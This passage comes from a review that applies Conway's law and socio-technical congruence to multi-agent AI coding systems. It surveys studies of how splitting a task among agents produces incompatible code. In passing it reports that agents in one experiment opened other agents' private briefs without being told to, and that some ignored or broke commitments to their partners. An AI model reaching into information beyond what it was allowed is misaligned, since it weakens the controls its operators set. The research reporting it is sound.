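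Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, tried to predict which parts of Windows Vista would fail in the six months after release. They calculated eight organisational measures for each of 3,404 binaries, the compiled files that make up the system, which together contained more than 50 million lines of code. The measures included how many engineers had edited the binary, how many of those engineers had since left the company, the level in the hierarchy of the lowest manager whose staff made at least three quarters of the edits, and how many organisations had each made more than a tenth of the edits.

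They compared this model with five others based on more familiar measures. Precision is the share of binaries flagged as failure-prone that really were. Recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged.

| Basis of the prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Code coverage (how much of the code the tests ran) | 83.8% | 54.4% |
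| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Code churn (how much the code changed) | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organisational model is the best on both measures. It also held up in 50 trials in which the researchers built it on a random two thirds of the binaries and tested it on the rest. All the binaries came from the same product, though, so the result does not show that the model would work on another company's software, or even on the next version of Windows.

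None of the study's eight measures records whether the engineers behind two dependent binaries talked to each other, so it doesn't test whether missing communication predicts defects, though people often cite it as support for Conway's law. The measures describe how many people worked on a binary and how concentrated its ownership was. One of them, the number of edits, is also one of the three measures in the code churn model, so the "organisational" model includes a measure of coding activity. Nagappan and colleagues did not report a model that combined organisational and code measures, which would have shown how much the organisational ones add. The study is still strong evidence that diffuse ownership is a warning sign of defects.

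### No effect in 25 open-source projects

The largest attempt to confirm the link between congruence and quality failed. *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* (Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) covered 25 open-source projects, including Hadoop, Spark and Subversion, most with many years of records.

The researchers divided each project's history into three-month windows and looked for two patterns, in which two developers changed either the same file or two files that depended on each other. Each pair of developers counted for congruence if they had communicated and against it if they had not. The researchers defined a dependency in three ways (one file uses another, the files changed together, or their text covers similar concepts) and communication in three ways (email, comments on an issue tracker, or both). They measured quality by the density of bugs in each file and by the amount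 of code that changed, which made 18 combinations in all.

To test whether the patterns could have arisen by chance, the researchers compared each network with random versions in which every developer and file kept the same number of links. Chance was very unlikely to explain the real patterns, so developers' communication was related in some way to their technical work.

Mauerer and colleagues found no relationship between congruence and either bugs or the amount of change. They also checked whether communication in one period improved quality in a later one, and found no such effect. They add that any effect they might have missed would be orders of magnitude smaller than the effects of other factors.

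The open-source setting could be one reason for the conflict with the earlier results. Open-source contributors often coordinate through the code itself, so a missing conversation may matter less to them than to people in a company, who see less of each other's work. But the setting cannot fully explain the conflict, because Cataldo and Herbsleb cite research in which open-source developers with higher congruence performed better individually, though that research did not measure defects.

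The studies also measured communication differently. Cataldo and Herbsleb looked at coordination around each piece of work, while Mauerer and colleagues recorded whether developers communicated over three months, but not how much. They deliberately ignored volume because two developers may argue at length about trivia or settle something serious in two messages. But a link in their data then shows only that two people were in touch, not that they discussed the dependency between their files.

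Bugs can also cause communication. A file with many bugs attracts many comments on the issue tracker, and those comments create links between the developers who worked on it. This would raise congruence for the buggiest files and could hide a real benefit of congruence. This explanation is less convincing for the versions of the analysis that used only email, where the result was the same.

The positive results on congruence come mostly from one group of researchers. Cataldo and Herbsleb both worked on the original measure, so their study of a second company replicates the finding in a new setting, but not independently. The negative result covers many more projects. One could reasonably expect a modest effect in companies, and little or none in projects where everyone can see and change the work.

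### Difficult components

Differences in difficulty could also confound every positive result here. Managers may assign more people, from several teams, to a component that is much harder to build than the others. Those people have more dependencies to track and miss more of them. The component also has more defects because it is hard. Congruence would then be low where defects are common, even if talking more would have prevented none of them.

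The Vista study is especially vulnerable to this problem. A difficult or important binary will attract more engineers, edits and organisations, all of which raise its predicted risk of failure in the organisational model. These measures can still predict failures if they only reflect difficulty, but in that case reorganising the teams may not help a manager reduce failures, so the distinction matters a great deal.

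Cataldo and Herbsleb did the most to rule out the possibility that difficult work causes both mismatched communication and defects. Their models of failure account for the size of each file, the average size of its changes, the number and arrangement of its dependencies, and how many colleagues its busiest developer had to coordinate with. Congruence was still associated with failures after these adjustments. But such records don't capture other kinds of difficulty, such as an unclear requirement or an unfamiliar technology, and either could cause both confusion between teams and bugs. At Pratt & Whitney, the engineers' accounts trace failures to interfaces that specific teams did not discuss. This is better evidence of a cause, but it covers only two failures.

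None of these researchers changed who talked to whom while keeping the work the same. Doing so would separate the effect of a missing conversation from the effect of a hard component, but it is very difficult in a company that is trying to ship an engine or an operating system.

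## What carries over from human organisations to agents

Researchers can give the same task to the same agents many times and change only which agents can talk to each other, an experiment they could not run at Pratt & Whitney or Microsoft. But to apply Conway's law to multi-agent systems, they have to specify which organisation shapes which product.

A company's structure may shape the agent system it builds, so that three departments produce three agents that barely communicate. The system's structure may in turn shape what the agents produce, such as a program or a report. Evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other. Someone auditing a pipeline mostly needs evidence about the second, because it concerns where the pipeline's output will go wrong.

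### From the developers to the agent system

Some practitioners assume the first relation holds. tianpan.co's *Conway's Law for AI Systems* (2026) argues that every boundary in a company becomes a likely point of failure in its agents, but gives no data.

Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, gives the most detailed evidence. Mason examined the February 2026 system prompts (the standing instructions that developers give an agent) of three coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Mason split the longest prompt, Claude Code's 1,490 lines, into 56 blocks, checked related blocks against each other and found 21 problems. Thirteen were rules repeated in two or three places with slightly different wording. Four were direct contradictions, all involving a to-do list tool. The general instructions required the agent always to use the tool, while the instructions for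 saving code changes and submitting them for review forbade it. An agent saving its changes had to break one of these rules, and no error message appeared. A simple program could have caught 20 of the 21 problems.

Mason argues that such contradictions occur where separately written parts meet, as Conway's law would suggest. The four contradictions are between general and task-specific parts, but Mason inferred from the text that these parts were written separately. The prompt came from a published software package, which doesn't show who wrote which lines, and one person adding a section months later could have made the same mistake. Most pairs of blocks in a long prompt also come from different parts of it, so most contradictions would cross a boundary even if authorship made no difference. Google assembles the Gemini CLI prompt from modules, and its worst problems were between them. In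 one case, compressing a long conversation could destroy saved information. This is a second example of the pattern, but three prompts are too few to establish a general rule.

Some evidence also counts against a strong version of the first relation. In *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite*, Dai (2026) read the source code of three agent harnesses from very different organisations: LangChain, a venture-backed company; Earendil, where two engineers led the work; and the AI lab DeepSeek. The harnesses started from opposing philosophies but ended up with five features in common, including a small main loop and a session record that the program only adds to. DeepSeek's harness reuses some of Earendil's code, so these are not three independent cases. Dai also studied the code and its history, but not who talked to whom. Still, the demands of long tasks seem to have outweighed large differences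 between the developers.

### From the agents to what they produce

The second relation has better evidence. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, did 1,902 runs in which teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents worked on small programming tasks. Any agent could message any other. In one task, each agent held part of a single specification, so each needed the parts held by all the others. In the other, the program was a chain of steps owned by different agents, who mainly had to agree with the owners of neighbouring steps.

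The researchers counted two agents as partners if one had sent the other at least two messages. In teams of four, agents averaged 2.92 partners out of a possible 3 when the specification was shared, and 1.57 on the chain. Agents on a four-step chain who talked only to their neighbours would average 1.5, so the communication came close to mirroring the task. It didn't match exactly, because in some chain teams three agents all talked to one another. Each brief named the preceding step, which may have steered agents towards the right contact.

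With sixteen agents on a sixteen-step chain, the average number of one-to-one messaging partners fell to 0.28, yet all 20 runs succeeded. These teams sent messages to everyone at once or coordinated through shared files, much as open-source developers coordinate through code. An auditor who looked only at one-to-one messages would have expected them to fail.

Teams of two and four agents each succeeded in nine of ten runs at writing an eight-step invoicing program, but teams of eight failed in all ten. In the eight-agent teams, one agent had instructions to pass the tax on unrounded, and the next had instructions to round every figure once at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent owned both steps and could reconcile them. The eight-agent teams discussed rounding in every run and still produced incompatible code. For agents, then, communication between the owners of two steps is a poor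 measure of whether they have agreed on a choice.

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had OpenAI's Codex rebuild existing programs, either as a single agent or with up to 20 subagents, and compared the structure of the code. For a program that displays differences between files, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent put all 7,728 lines in one file, while a team wrote 22 files. This resembles Conway's story about the two compilers. However, the team's prompt required the orchestrator to give each subagent its own module and never let two of them write the same file, which explains at least part of the result. The gap also shrank with a newer model. Across three programs, the median number of files from a single agent rose from 1 with GPT-5.6 Sol to 21 with GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with 26 for teams using the newer model.

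How agents are organised can affect the code they write, even within a single function. In *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Ashrafi (2026) compared six arrangements of agents on 164 short programming problems and found that some produced code 50–130% more complex than others, with no gain in accuracy. Adding a planning agent made the code more complex, and adding an agent that ran and repaired the code brought the complexity back down. The study used models from the old GPT-4o family, and it doesn't show whether a program's components mirror the structure of the team that wrote it, because a single function has no separate components.

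The normative form of mirroring implies that dividing closely connected work should do more harm than dividing independent work. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) reports a small test of this. On a tightly connected code migration, Codex succeeded in all three runs with one worker but in only two of six when it divided the work. On a set of independent fixes of similar size, it succeeded in all three runs either way. These results fit the prediction, but with so few runs the difference could easily be due to chance.

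No published study appears to compare the messages agents exchanged with the dependencies in the software they wrote, so mirroring in agent-built software still lacks a direct test. Many systems already have the logs and code needed for one.

### The augmented Conway hypothesis

Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, propose a test that covers both relations. It uses four graphs:

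- human communication, or which people talk to each other
- agent delegation, or who hands work to which agent
- context dependency, or which pieces of work rely on the same information
- software dependency, or which parts of the program depend on each other or change together

The graphs have different kinds of nodes, so researchers would first have to convert them all into links between the same tasks or modules. For each pair of modules with a software dependency, they could then check which of the other three graphs also connect the two.

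Wang and Liu use the example of a shop that splits the order status "cancelled" in two, with "expired" for orders whose payment timed out. One agent changes the server and another changes the customers' software. Suppose the engineers responsible have discussed the new status, but the second agent's context still contains the old definition. The engineers have communicated about the dependency, but the agents have no shared context that covers it, so their changes will conflict even though each can pass its own tests.

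The augmented Conway hypothesis is that the graphs of delegation and context among agents help to explain outcomes such as rework, integration conflicts and defects, even after accounting for human communication. Wang and Liu present no data, but researchers could test the hypothesis by predicting these outcomes from human communication alone and then adding the two agent graphs. If the predictions don't improve, the hypothesis is wrong. An improvement would not prove causation, because difficult modules may attract both more delegation and more defects, as in the human studies. Where one person starts a run and reads the result, human communication hardly varies, so of the three graphs only delegation and context could explain why some handoffs fail.

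### A worked example

Suppose an orchestrator divides an invoicing program among four subagents. A reads the orders, B calculates the tax, C lays out the invoices and D emails them. The subagents can communicate only with the orchestrator, and their work has four dependencies:

| Dependency | What both agents must choose alike | Do the briefs settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | Whether amounts are in cents or euros | Yes |
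| B–C | When to round | Yes |
| C–D | How to name the invoice files | No |
| A–D | How to write customer numbers | No |

If the briefs described only each agent's own job, congruence (the share of dependencies covered) would be 0. Including the first two choices in the briefs raises it to 2/4, or 0.5, and we would expect faults at the two uncovered dependencies, C–D and A–D.

All four subagents can reach one another through the orchestrator. If that counted as coverage, every centralised system would get a perfect score and the measure would be useless. A better rule is that a dependency is covered when the same decision is in both agents' contexts. The teams that argued about rounding would fail this test because each agent's brief contained only half of the convention.

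An uncovered dependency won't always cause a fault, because two agents may happen to make the same choice. Suppose there are two ways to write a customer number, and each agent independently picks the more common one with probability p. They clash with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% if p is 0.5 and 18% if p is 0.9. If both uncovered dependencies work this way, the chance of at least one clash is 75% when p is 0.5 and about 33% when p is 0.9. An auditor can therefore use congruence to decide where to look, but the number of faults also depends on how predictable the agents' choices are.

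### How agents differ from employees

Employees learn things over lunch or, as at Pratt & Whitney, through a third team. An agent works only from what is in its context, so structure should matter more for agents than for people. The gaps are also easier to measure with agents, since software can log every message. But agents do find unofficial channels. In 129 of Destefanis and Aste's runs, agents opened another agent's private brief without being told to. An auditor should therefore work from the traces, because the planned topology may leave out paths that agents used. Even the traces can miss some, such as files that an agent opens through the command line.

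Copies of one model are also more alike than colleagues are. This helps when two agents must guess the same format, as in the calculation above, but it makes them worse at checking each other, because both may overlook the same thing. Two agents shown separately on a diagram may therefore provide much less than two independent opinions. Wang and Liu list this false independence among the main ways that teams of people and agents fail. Thomson Reuters reports that, in a game for testing agent teams, teams that mixed different models beat those that relied on the newest model.

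Most agents start each run with no memory of earlier ones. The experienced developers in Cataldo and Herbsleb's study learned over time whom to contact. A new subagent has only its instructions and files, but it also has no old habits. Lyu and colleagues compared agents resuming a long session with new agents starting from the same code. In one case, the resumed agent spent its first hour on the only open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed the same tests. New sessions passed 10 to 20 more within half an hour. The mirroring trap that Colfer and Baldwin describe could still arise if saved instructions reflect an old division of the work.

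A company reorganisation takes months, whereas a developer can rearrange agents by editing a file. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) points out that researchers can change only the rules of communication while keeping the agents, their goals and their information fixed. Some systems already search for a good structure automatically, and *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) reports that hierarchies found this way can outperform ones designed by people. But the edit has to change what agents do. When Destefanis and Aste told one agent that it was the coordinator, messages did not concentrate on it and the team was no more likely to succeed. Lyu and colleagues found that, on randomly chosen tasks, using subagents cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as using one agent and raised the share of tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points.

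### Whether copying human teams is the mistake

Some researchers think the whole comparison misleads developers. *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that programmers divided software into modules and hid the details of each mainly because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. A language model can take in millions of tokens but has no lasting memory of its own. Hiding part of the program therefore deprives the model of information it could have used, and it has no past experience to fill the gap. Still more information is lost when agents pass work to each other in ordinary language.

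Wang and colleagues describe a "phantom bureaucracy" in which agents play the roles of a software company. A user makes a vague request, and the product manager agent turns it into a detailed but mistaken specification. A human developer might remember an earlier decision and object, but the developer agent has nothing to compare the specification with, so it builds what was specified. The testing agent then confirms that the program matches the specification. Wang and colleagues would instead let agents see the whole program and coordinate through signals left in the code. They concede that modules also help to control dependencies and verify software, and that human-like roles make it easier to hold someone accountable. Their examples are hypothetical, and they report no experiment.

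The objection is a good reason to compare every team with a single-agent baseline. Lyu and colleagues found that, at equal cost, one agent matched or beat a team on random tasks. But an agent with a large context can still fail to attend to all of it, as the agent stuck on one item in its notes shows. Practices borrowed from human teams can also help. *CodeTeam* (Wang et al., 2026) describes a framework with design reviews, task assignment and code review that generated better-structured programs than an earlier system. The framework's lead shrank from 5.65 points on easy programs to 2.05 on hard ones, whose modules depend on each other more, so these practices did not solve the problem of dense dependencies.

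Whether developers should copy human teams is a separate question from where the resulting systems fail. Two parts of a program have to agree on how to round numbers, whether people or agents write them. If agents coordinate through signals in the code, those signals are their communication, and one can still ask which dependencies the signals cover. The phantom bureaucracy can also be predicted from a system's structure, because the error survives when no later agent can see the original request.

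### Four predictions

If structure predicts failure in agent systems, four things should be true. Only the first comes directly from the mirroring hypothesis, while the other three follow from the information each agent has access to.

1. Incompatible choices should gather at uncovered dependencies. If clashes are just as common where both agents have the same decision in their contexts, coverage is not a useful guide.
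2. The loss of information should grow with the number of handoffs. If each handoff preserved 90% of the findings, about 73% would survive three handoffs and 59% would survive five. A system that loses everything at one particular step would not fit this pattern.
3. How far an error spreads should depend on whether correct information has another path to the final decision, and on whether an agent there compares the two. An extra path without a check might only deliver the error twice.
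4. Different topologies should produce different kinds of failure. A line of agents should tend to lose what an early stage left out, while a centralised system should be more exposed to mistakes by its orchestrator. If the mix of failures is the same once researchers account for the task and the model, knowing the topology won't tell an auditor which kind to look for.

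## How splitting a task creates gaps and unchecked assumptions

Most task descriptions leave some choices open. Someone who asks for a program to record students' marks probably won't say how it should store the students. A Python program could keep them in a list, which holds items in order, or a dictionary, which finds each item by a label such as a name. Either works as long as every part of the program uses the same one.

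An agent writing a program alone chooses how to store students, such as in a list or a dictionary, when it first writes code that stores one. That code is then in its context, so it can write the rest to match. If two agents each write half of the program, each makes this choice separately and treats it as a fact about the program. Neither asks the other, because nothing in its context shows a need to. Each half is consistent and may pass its own tests. The fault appears only when the halves run together and one agent's code tries to use the other's list as a dictionary.

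In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, a post for the coding-agent company Cognition, Yan (2025) sums up the problem as "actions carry implicit decisions". In Yan's hypothetical example, an orchestrator splits up the job of cloning the game Flappy Bird, in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. One subagent builds a background that looks like Super Mario, and another builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. Copying the user's request into both briefs might not prevent this, because the orchestrator has usually talked with the user and looked things up by then, and any detail of that history could affect what the request means. Even subagents with the full history could draw the bird and the background in different styles, since neither can see the other's work. Yan concluded that developers should normally use a single agent, though the post contains no measurements.

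### Fifty-one classes, written by one agent or two

*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) measured how much splitting hurt performance on 51 programming tasks. Each task was to write a Python class, which is a group of functions (called methods) that share stored data. The constructor, the method that sets up that data, shows whether the class uses lists or dictionaries.

In the single-agent condition, one agent saw the constructor and wrote the whole class. In the split condition, two agents wrote alternate methods without seeing the constructor or each other's work. One had instructions to store data in lists, and the other had instructions to use dictionaries. A program then joined their methods and ran the tests. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. The experiment repeated this at four levels of detail:

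| What the agents received | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Short descriptions that don't name the data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Only the names of the methods and their inputs | 55.8% | 24.6% |

One task was to write a class for student records, with 31 tests. A single agent with the full description passed 30. When two agents each wrote part of the class from only the method names, one created three lists and the other created three dictionaries with the same names. The combined class passed none of the tests.

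Removing detail lowered the scores of both the single agent and the pair by about 33 points, so the gap between them stayed at roughly 30 to 35 points. The gap remained even with full descriptions, which suggests that vague descriptions were not the only reason the pair failed. Vagueness did hurt the pair more in relative terms, as its score fell from 66% of the single agent's with full descriptions and worked examples to 44% with method names alone. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, gave similar results, with gaps of 26 to 39 points.

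Results varied a lot between tasks. With the most detailed descriptions, the pair beat the single agent on about 14% of tasks. The number of methods in a class did not predict the size of the gap. Tasks were easy to split when their data was simple enough that a preference for lists or dictionaries made no difference.

### Coordination cost and hidden information

The single agent had two advantages: it made all the choices itself, and it could see the constructor. To separate them, Chacón Sartori ran a second experiment on 50 tasks, with the constructor either visible or hidden. These are the average scores over the four levels of detail:

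| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent** | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| **Two agents** | 56.6% | 41.2% |

When everyone could see the constructor, splitting the work lowered performance by about 16 points, which the paper calls the "coordination cost". Hiding the constructor from an agent working alone lowered performance by about 11 points, which is the effect of hidden information. The two effects add up to 27 points, but the full difference between the best and worst conditions is 31. The other four points arise because hiding the constructor hurt two agents more than it hurt one.

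The 16 points do not isolate the effect of splitting the task. Even when the two agents could see the constructor and had orders to keep it unchanged, they still had opposing instructions about lists and dictionaries. The single agent had no such instruction. The split agents also ran with a setting that makes a model's output more varied. Chacón Sartori argues that the imposed preferences did not create the gap, because it persisted when both agents saw the same constructor. That doesn't follow, since the preferences were present in that condition too. A pair of agents with no imposed preferences would have been the right comparison, but the experiment doesn't include one.

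Two other features of the design probably enlarged the gap. Assigning methods to the agents alternately spread the dependencies between them as widely as possible, while a sensible orchestrator would try to do the opposite. The agents also had no way to communicate. The experiment shows that the mechanism works as described, but its figures are probably higher than a typical split would produce.

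### Conflict reports and the full specification

Once two agents have produced incompatible halves, a developer could tell a third agent where they clash or give it a better specification. Chacón Sartori compared these on 53 tasks. The halves came from agents that had seen only the method names, and a merging agent then had to turn them into one working class:

| What the merging agent received besides the two halves | Tests passed |
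|---|---|
| Method names only | 52.7% |
| Method names and a report of the conflicts | 52.7% |
| The full specification | 88.9% |
| The full specification and a report of the conflicts | 82.3% |

The reports didn't help when the merging agent had the method names, and they slightly reduced the score when it had the full specification. On the student records, an agent with method names passed 14 of the 31 tests without a report and 2 with one. Learning that one half uses a list and the other a dictionary doesn't help the agent much if it has no way to tell which is right.

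Giving the merging agent the full specification restored the score to 88.3%, the same as a single agent doing the whole job on these tasks. However, the merging agent was then also a single agent with the whole specification, so it may have rewritten the class and taken little from the two halves. The result is good evidence that one agent with the full specification can repair the damage, but not that a full specification makes two agents' work fit together. In the main experiment, pairs with the most detailed descriptions still failed about 42% of the tests.

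The conflict reports came from a program that compares the structure of the two halves without using a language model. Chacón Sartori also tested how well it predicts failure, counting a task as failed if the joined code passed fewer than half of its tests:

| Level of detail | Tasks that failed | Precision (flagged tasks that failed) | Recall (failed tasks flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with examples | 35% | 43.5% | 55.6% |
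| Full descriptions without examples | 55% | 69.6% | 57.1% |
| Short descriptions | 69% | 82.1% | 65.7% |
| Method names only | 84% | 96.7% | 67.4% |

The program's precision of nearly 97% is high partly because 84% of the tasks at that level failed, so flagging every task would have been right 84% of the time. At each level, the program's precision is about 8 to 15 points higher than flagging everything would achieve. Even at its best, it misses about a third of the failures. If both agents use dictionaries but label the entries differently, their structures match and the program may find nothing wrong.

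### Newer models and agents that can talk

Later experiments drop the imposed preferences and let the agents communicate. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks based on real software projects. Each agent had to add a different feature, and the two features were compatible but affected related code. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent adding both features.

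The agents could message each other at any time, and did so in up to a fifth of their steps. This reduced merge conflicts, which occur when software can't automatically combine two changes to the same lines, but it did not significantly raise the success rate. Messages with exact line numbers helped the agents avoid overlapping edits, but the agents also had to agree on what to build. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use.

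Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs closely. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly announced what it was doing and the other carried on as if that work did not exist. Another 32% involved broken or uncheckable promises. So an agent can keep acting on an assumption after a message has contradicted it.

The best test with a more recent model is in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which tests Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 pairs of requests, each pair written as if by two developers on the same project. In 50 pairs, the requests competed for the same code. A joint solution existed, but combining two separate solutions would fail. For example, one developer might want sorting to ignore capitalization while the other wants an option to sort in reverse. In the other 35 pairs, the two changes had to fit together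 at an interface. For example, one agent might write a lookup function while the other writes code that uses its result.

| Arrangement | Both requests met, competing pairs | Both requests met, interface pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| An orchestrator with both requests, which delegates each one | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
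| Two agents at once, aware of each other but unable to talk | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents at once, able to exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents at once, with messages and each other's requests | 56% | 83% |

The drop from 62% to 16% is much steeper than any in Chacón Sartori's experiment, even though nobody had told these agents to work in incompatible ways. The figures show that a much stronger model than Claude Sonnet 4 still has the problem, and six other set-ups, using three models with downloadable weights, had the same pattern. Because the researchers kept only pairs of requests that required coordination, the figures don't show how often splitting causes trouble in ordinary work.

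The most informative results come from the agents that worked one after the other. Each still had only its own request, but the second could read the code that the first had written. That alone raised success on competing pairs from 16% to 54%, at almost the same cost. This would be expected if the failures come from choices that the other agent cannot see. The second agent still sometimes overwrote the first agent's work, and did so twice as often when it could also see the edit history. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that the history made the earlier changes look like failed attempts at the second agent's own request.

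When both halves of a competing pair worked alone but not together, there was nearly always a merge conflict, so the failure was visible. On the interface pairs, 53% of failures merged cleanly and then broke because the two halves used different names, function inputs or data formats, as in the list-and-dictionary problem. Checking only for merge conflicts would miss these failures.

Messages did little to raise success, mostly because the agents read them too late. About a third were never read, and only 21–23% reached the recipient's context before its first edit. The conversations were usually on the right subject, and most ended in a concrete agreement. Success rose much more when each agent also had its partner's request. In those runs, 85% of the conversations about competing requests settled which agent owned the disputed code.

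The orchestrator is the set-up most like systems in which one agent divides a single job. It had both requests before it delegated them, and it did almost as well as one agent. It succeeded on two fewer of the 50 competing pairs and three fewer of the 35 interface pairs, differences that could easily be chance. In the other six set-ups, average success fell more clearly, from 60% to 46% on competing pairs and from 72% to 59% on interface pairs.

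Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, tested different kinds of warning in a smaller experiment. One agent changed a program's invoice amounts from dollars to whole cents, while another wrote code to add them up. The changes merged without conflict, but the total was wrong unless the second agent allowed for the new unit. Every run failed with no warning, or with a vague one that a teammate might be editing a file. When given the exact new format and told to use it, Opus 4.8 succeeded in all 15 runs and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in three of five. These runs also merged the changes in a fixed order, so the wording may not be the only reason for the success. The result agrees with the merging experiment, in which reporting the conflict did not help the agent but giving it the correct decision did.

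### Splits that follow the dependencies

If incompatible choices arise at dependencies between agents, a better split should keep strongly dependent work together. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, express this as a quantity to minimise:

T(P) = W(P) + α × C(P)

P is a way of dividing a program's files among agents. W(P) is the time taken by the longest series of steps that must be done in order. C(P) is the total strength of the dependencies between files that belong to different agents, and α is the weight given to those dependencies.

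Suppose a program has four files, A to D, which take 10 minutes each. B depends on A and D depends on C, both with a strength of 8, and D also depends on A with a strength of 1. If α is 1, the options compare as follows:

| Division of the files | W | C | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent writes everything | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| One agent writes A and B, another writes C and D | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| One agent writes A and C, another writes B and D | 30 | 17 | 47 |
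| Each file has its own agent | 20 | 17 | 37 |

Dividing the work along its dependencies nearly halves the formula's total for time and communication, while two agents do worse than one if the division cuts across those dependencies. The formula doesn't measure correctness, so it doesn't show whether dividing along dependencies also produces better code.

Yang and Nie's group tested this with a system called Co-Coder. It groups closely linked files, gives files that many others use to separate agents, and starts each file only when the files it depends on are finished. The researchers compared it with three alternatives on 28 Python projects. All four arrangements had the same outline of the files and their interfaces, and all used the small model GPT-5 mini:

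| Arrangement | Tests passed, 10 small projects | Tests passed, 18 larger projects |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56.8% | 20.1% |
| One agent per file | 57.7% | 23.3% |
| Claude Code agent team | 54.1% | 16.3% |
| Co-Coder | 68.1% | 34.1% |

Co-Coder also cost 28% less than a single agent on the small projects and 35% less on the larger ones. Among the larger projects, its advantage over one agent tended to grow with dependency density (a correlation of 0.65 across 16 projects). A team can therefore do better than one agent even on tightly connected work, if the split takes the dependencies into account.

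Yang and colleagues changed both the grouping of files and the order of the work, so we can't tell from their experiment which mattered more. The order may have mattered a lot, because an agent that starts later can read the choices in the finished files. The poor result for agent teams is weak evidence about Claude Code in normal use, because Claude Code was running another company's small model. A stronger single agent might also leave less room for improvement, as Lyu and colleagues' results with much newer models suggest.

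Engineers have long known that the computers in a distributed system, a group of computers working on a shared job, can overwrite each other's data or act on old versions of it. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of up to five agents whose work a program had divided in advance with teams that divided it themselves. The teams wrote 20 short functions, some of which depended on earlier ones. The program gave each chain of dependent functions to a single agent.

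The self-organising teams had a median of 19 failed tests during a run, compared with 4 for the teams with assigned work. Agents in the self-organising teams edited the same file at the same time, rewrote files that teammates had finished, and tried to write functions before the functions they depended on existed. In one run, three agents claimed the task of writing a function to format numbers. One announced it would round to two decimal places and another chose three.

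Dependencies also limit how much time a team can save. Amdahl's law, a standard result about parallel computing, gives the greatest possible speed-up as

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that can run in parallel and s is the number of agents. With five agents, the limit is about 3.6 times as fast if p is 0.9, but only 1.2 times if p is 0.2. Teams with assigned work were a median of 1.36 times as fast as one agent. Self-organising teams were slower than one agent, at 0.88 times. That comparison flatters them, because Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that hit the time limit and excluded those that kept failing, and only self-organising teams had this problem.

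Fixed assignments also let one slow agent hold up everyone else. The typical wait for the slowest teammate was 2.6 seconds per round with assigned work and 1.4 seconds without. For these tasks, avoiding most of the conflicts is worth that small delay.

### What developers do now

Yan's 2025 post and Anthropic's description of its research system, published the next day, mostly concern different kinds of work, though they are often read as opposites. Anthropic's subagents search and report, while Yan was worried about agents that write parts of the same product. If two subagents search for the same thing, as happened with the vague briefs about the chip shortage, the system wastes money and may leave part of the question unanswered, whereas two agents that write incompatible code break the program.

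Anthropic responded by teaching the orchestrator how to delegate. Its instructions covered what a good brief contains and how many agents to use: one for a simple fact, two to four for a direct comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. Early versions had sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. Teaching slides from UT Austin give an example of a brief that sets limits a role name such as "researcher" would not. It asks for the measured costs of agent teams, from official Anthropic sources only, in at most five claims with supporting passages, and tells the subagent to stop after three sources.

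Some coding systems now write down the shared choices before the agents start. *AECP* (2026) describes several, including Contract-Coding. Its agents work from one document that defines the interfaces, and the system checks their code against it. Claude Code's agent teams instead use a lead agent, a shared record of tasks and direct messages between teammates.

Ten months after advising against multi-agent systems, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition was using some successfully. In most of them, only one agent writes, and the others advise or review. Cognition's reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes by its coding agent, and about 58% of them are severe. The reviewer works best when it has not seen the coding agent's context. Sharing context helps agents make matching choices, but a reviewer without it has to work out what the program does from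 the code, and may question an assumption that the coding agent took for granted.

Cognition also lets a manager agent divide large jobs among several coding agents, but Yan considers free-form networks of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction". These are a company's observations about its own product, without a controlled comparison, though they agree with the experiments on agents working at the same time. Getting the managers to work took more effort than Cognition expected. They tended to give overly detailed orders about code they did not know well, and they assumed the agents under them could see everything they could. A manager that makes this mistake will leave decisions the other agents need out of its briefs.

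## How summarising upward loses findings and protects the top agent

The orchestrator sends subagents their instructions in briefs, and they return their findings as summaries. A subagent may read forty web pages and return a few paragraphs, so most of what it read never enters the orchestrator's context, which is often the reason for delegating. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, in the Claude Code documentation, recommends a subagent when a side task would flood the main conversation with search results, logs or files that won't be used again. But the summary may also leave out something the orchestrator needed. Rong He's *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* models this trade-off mathematically and estimates the model's constants from traces.

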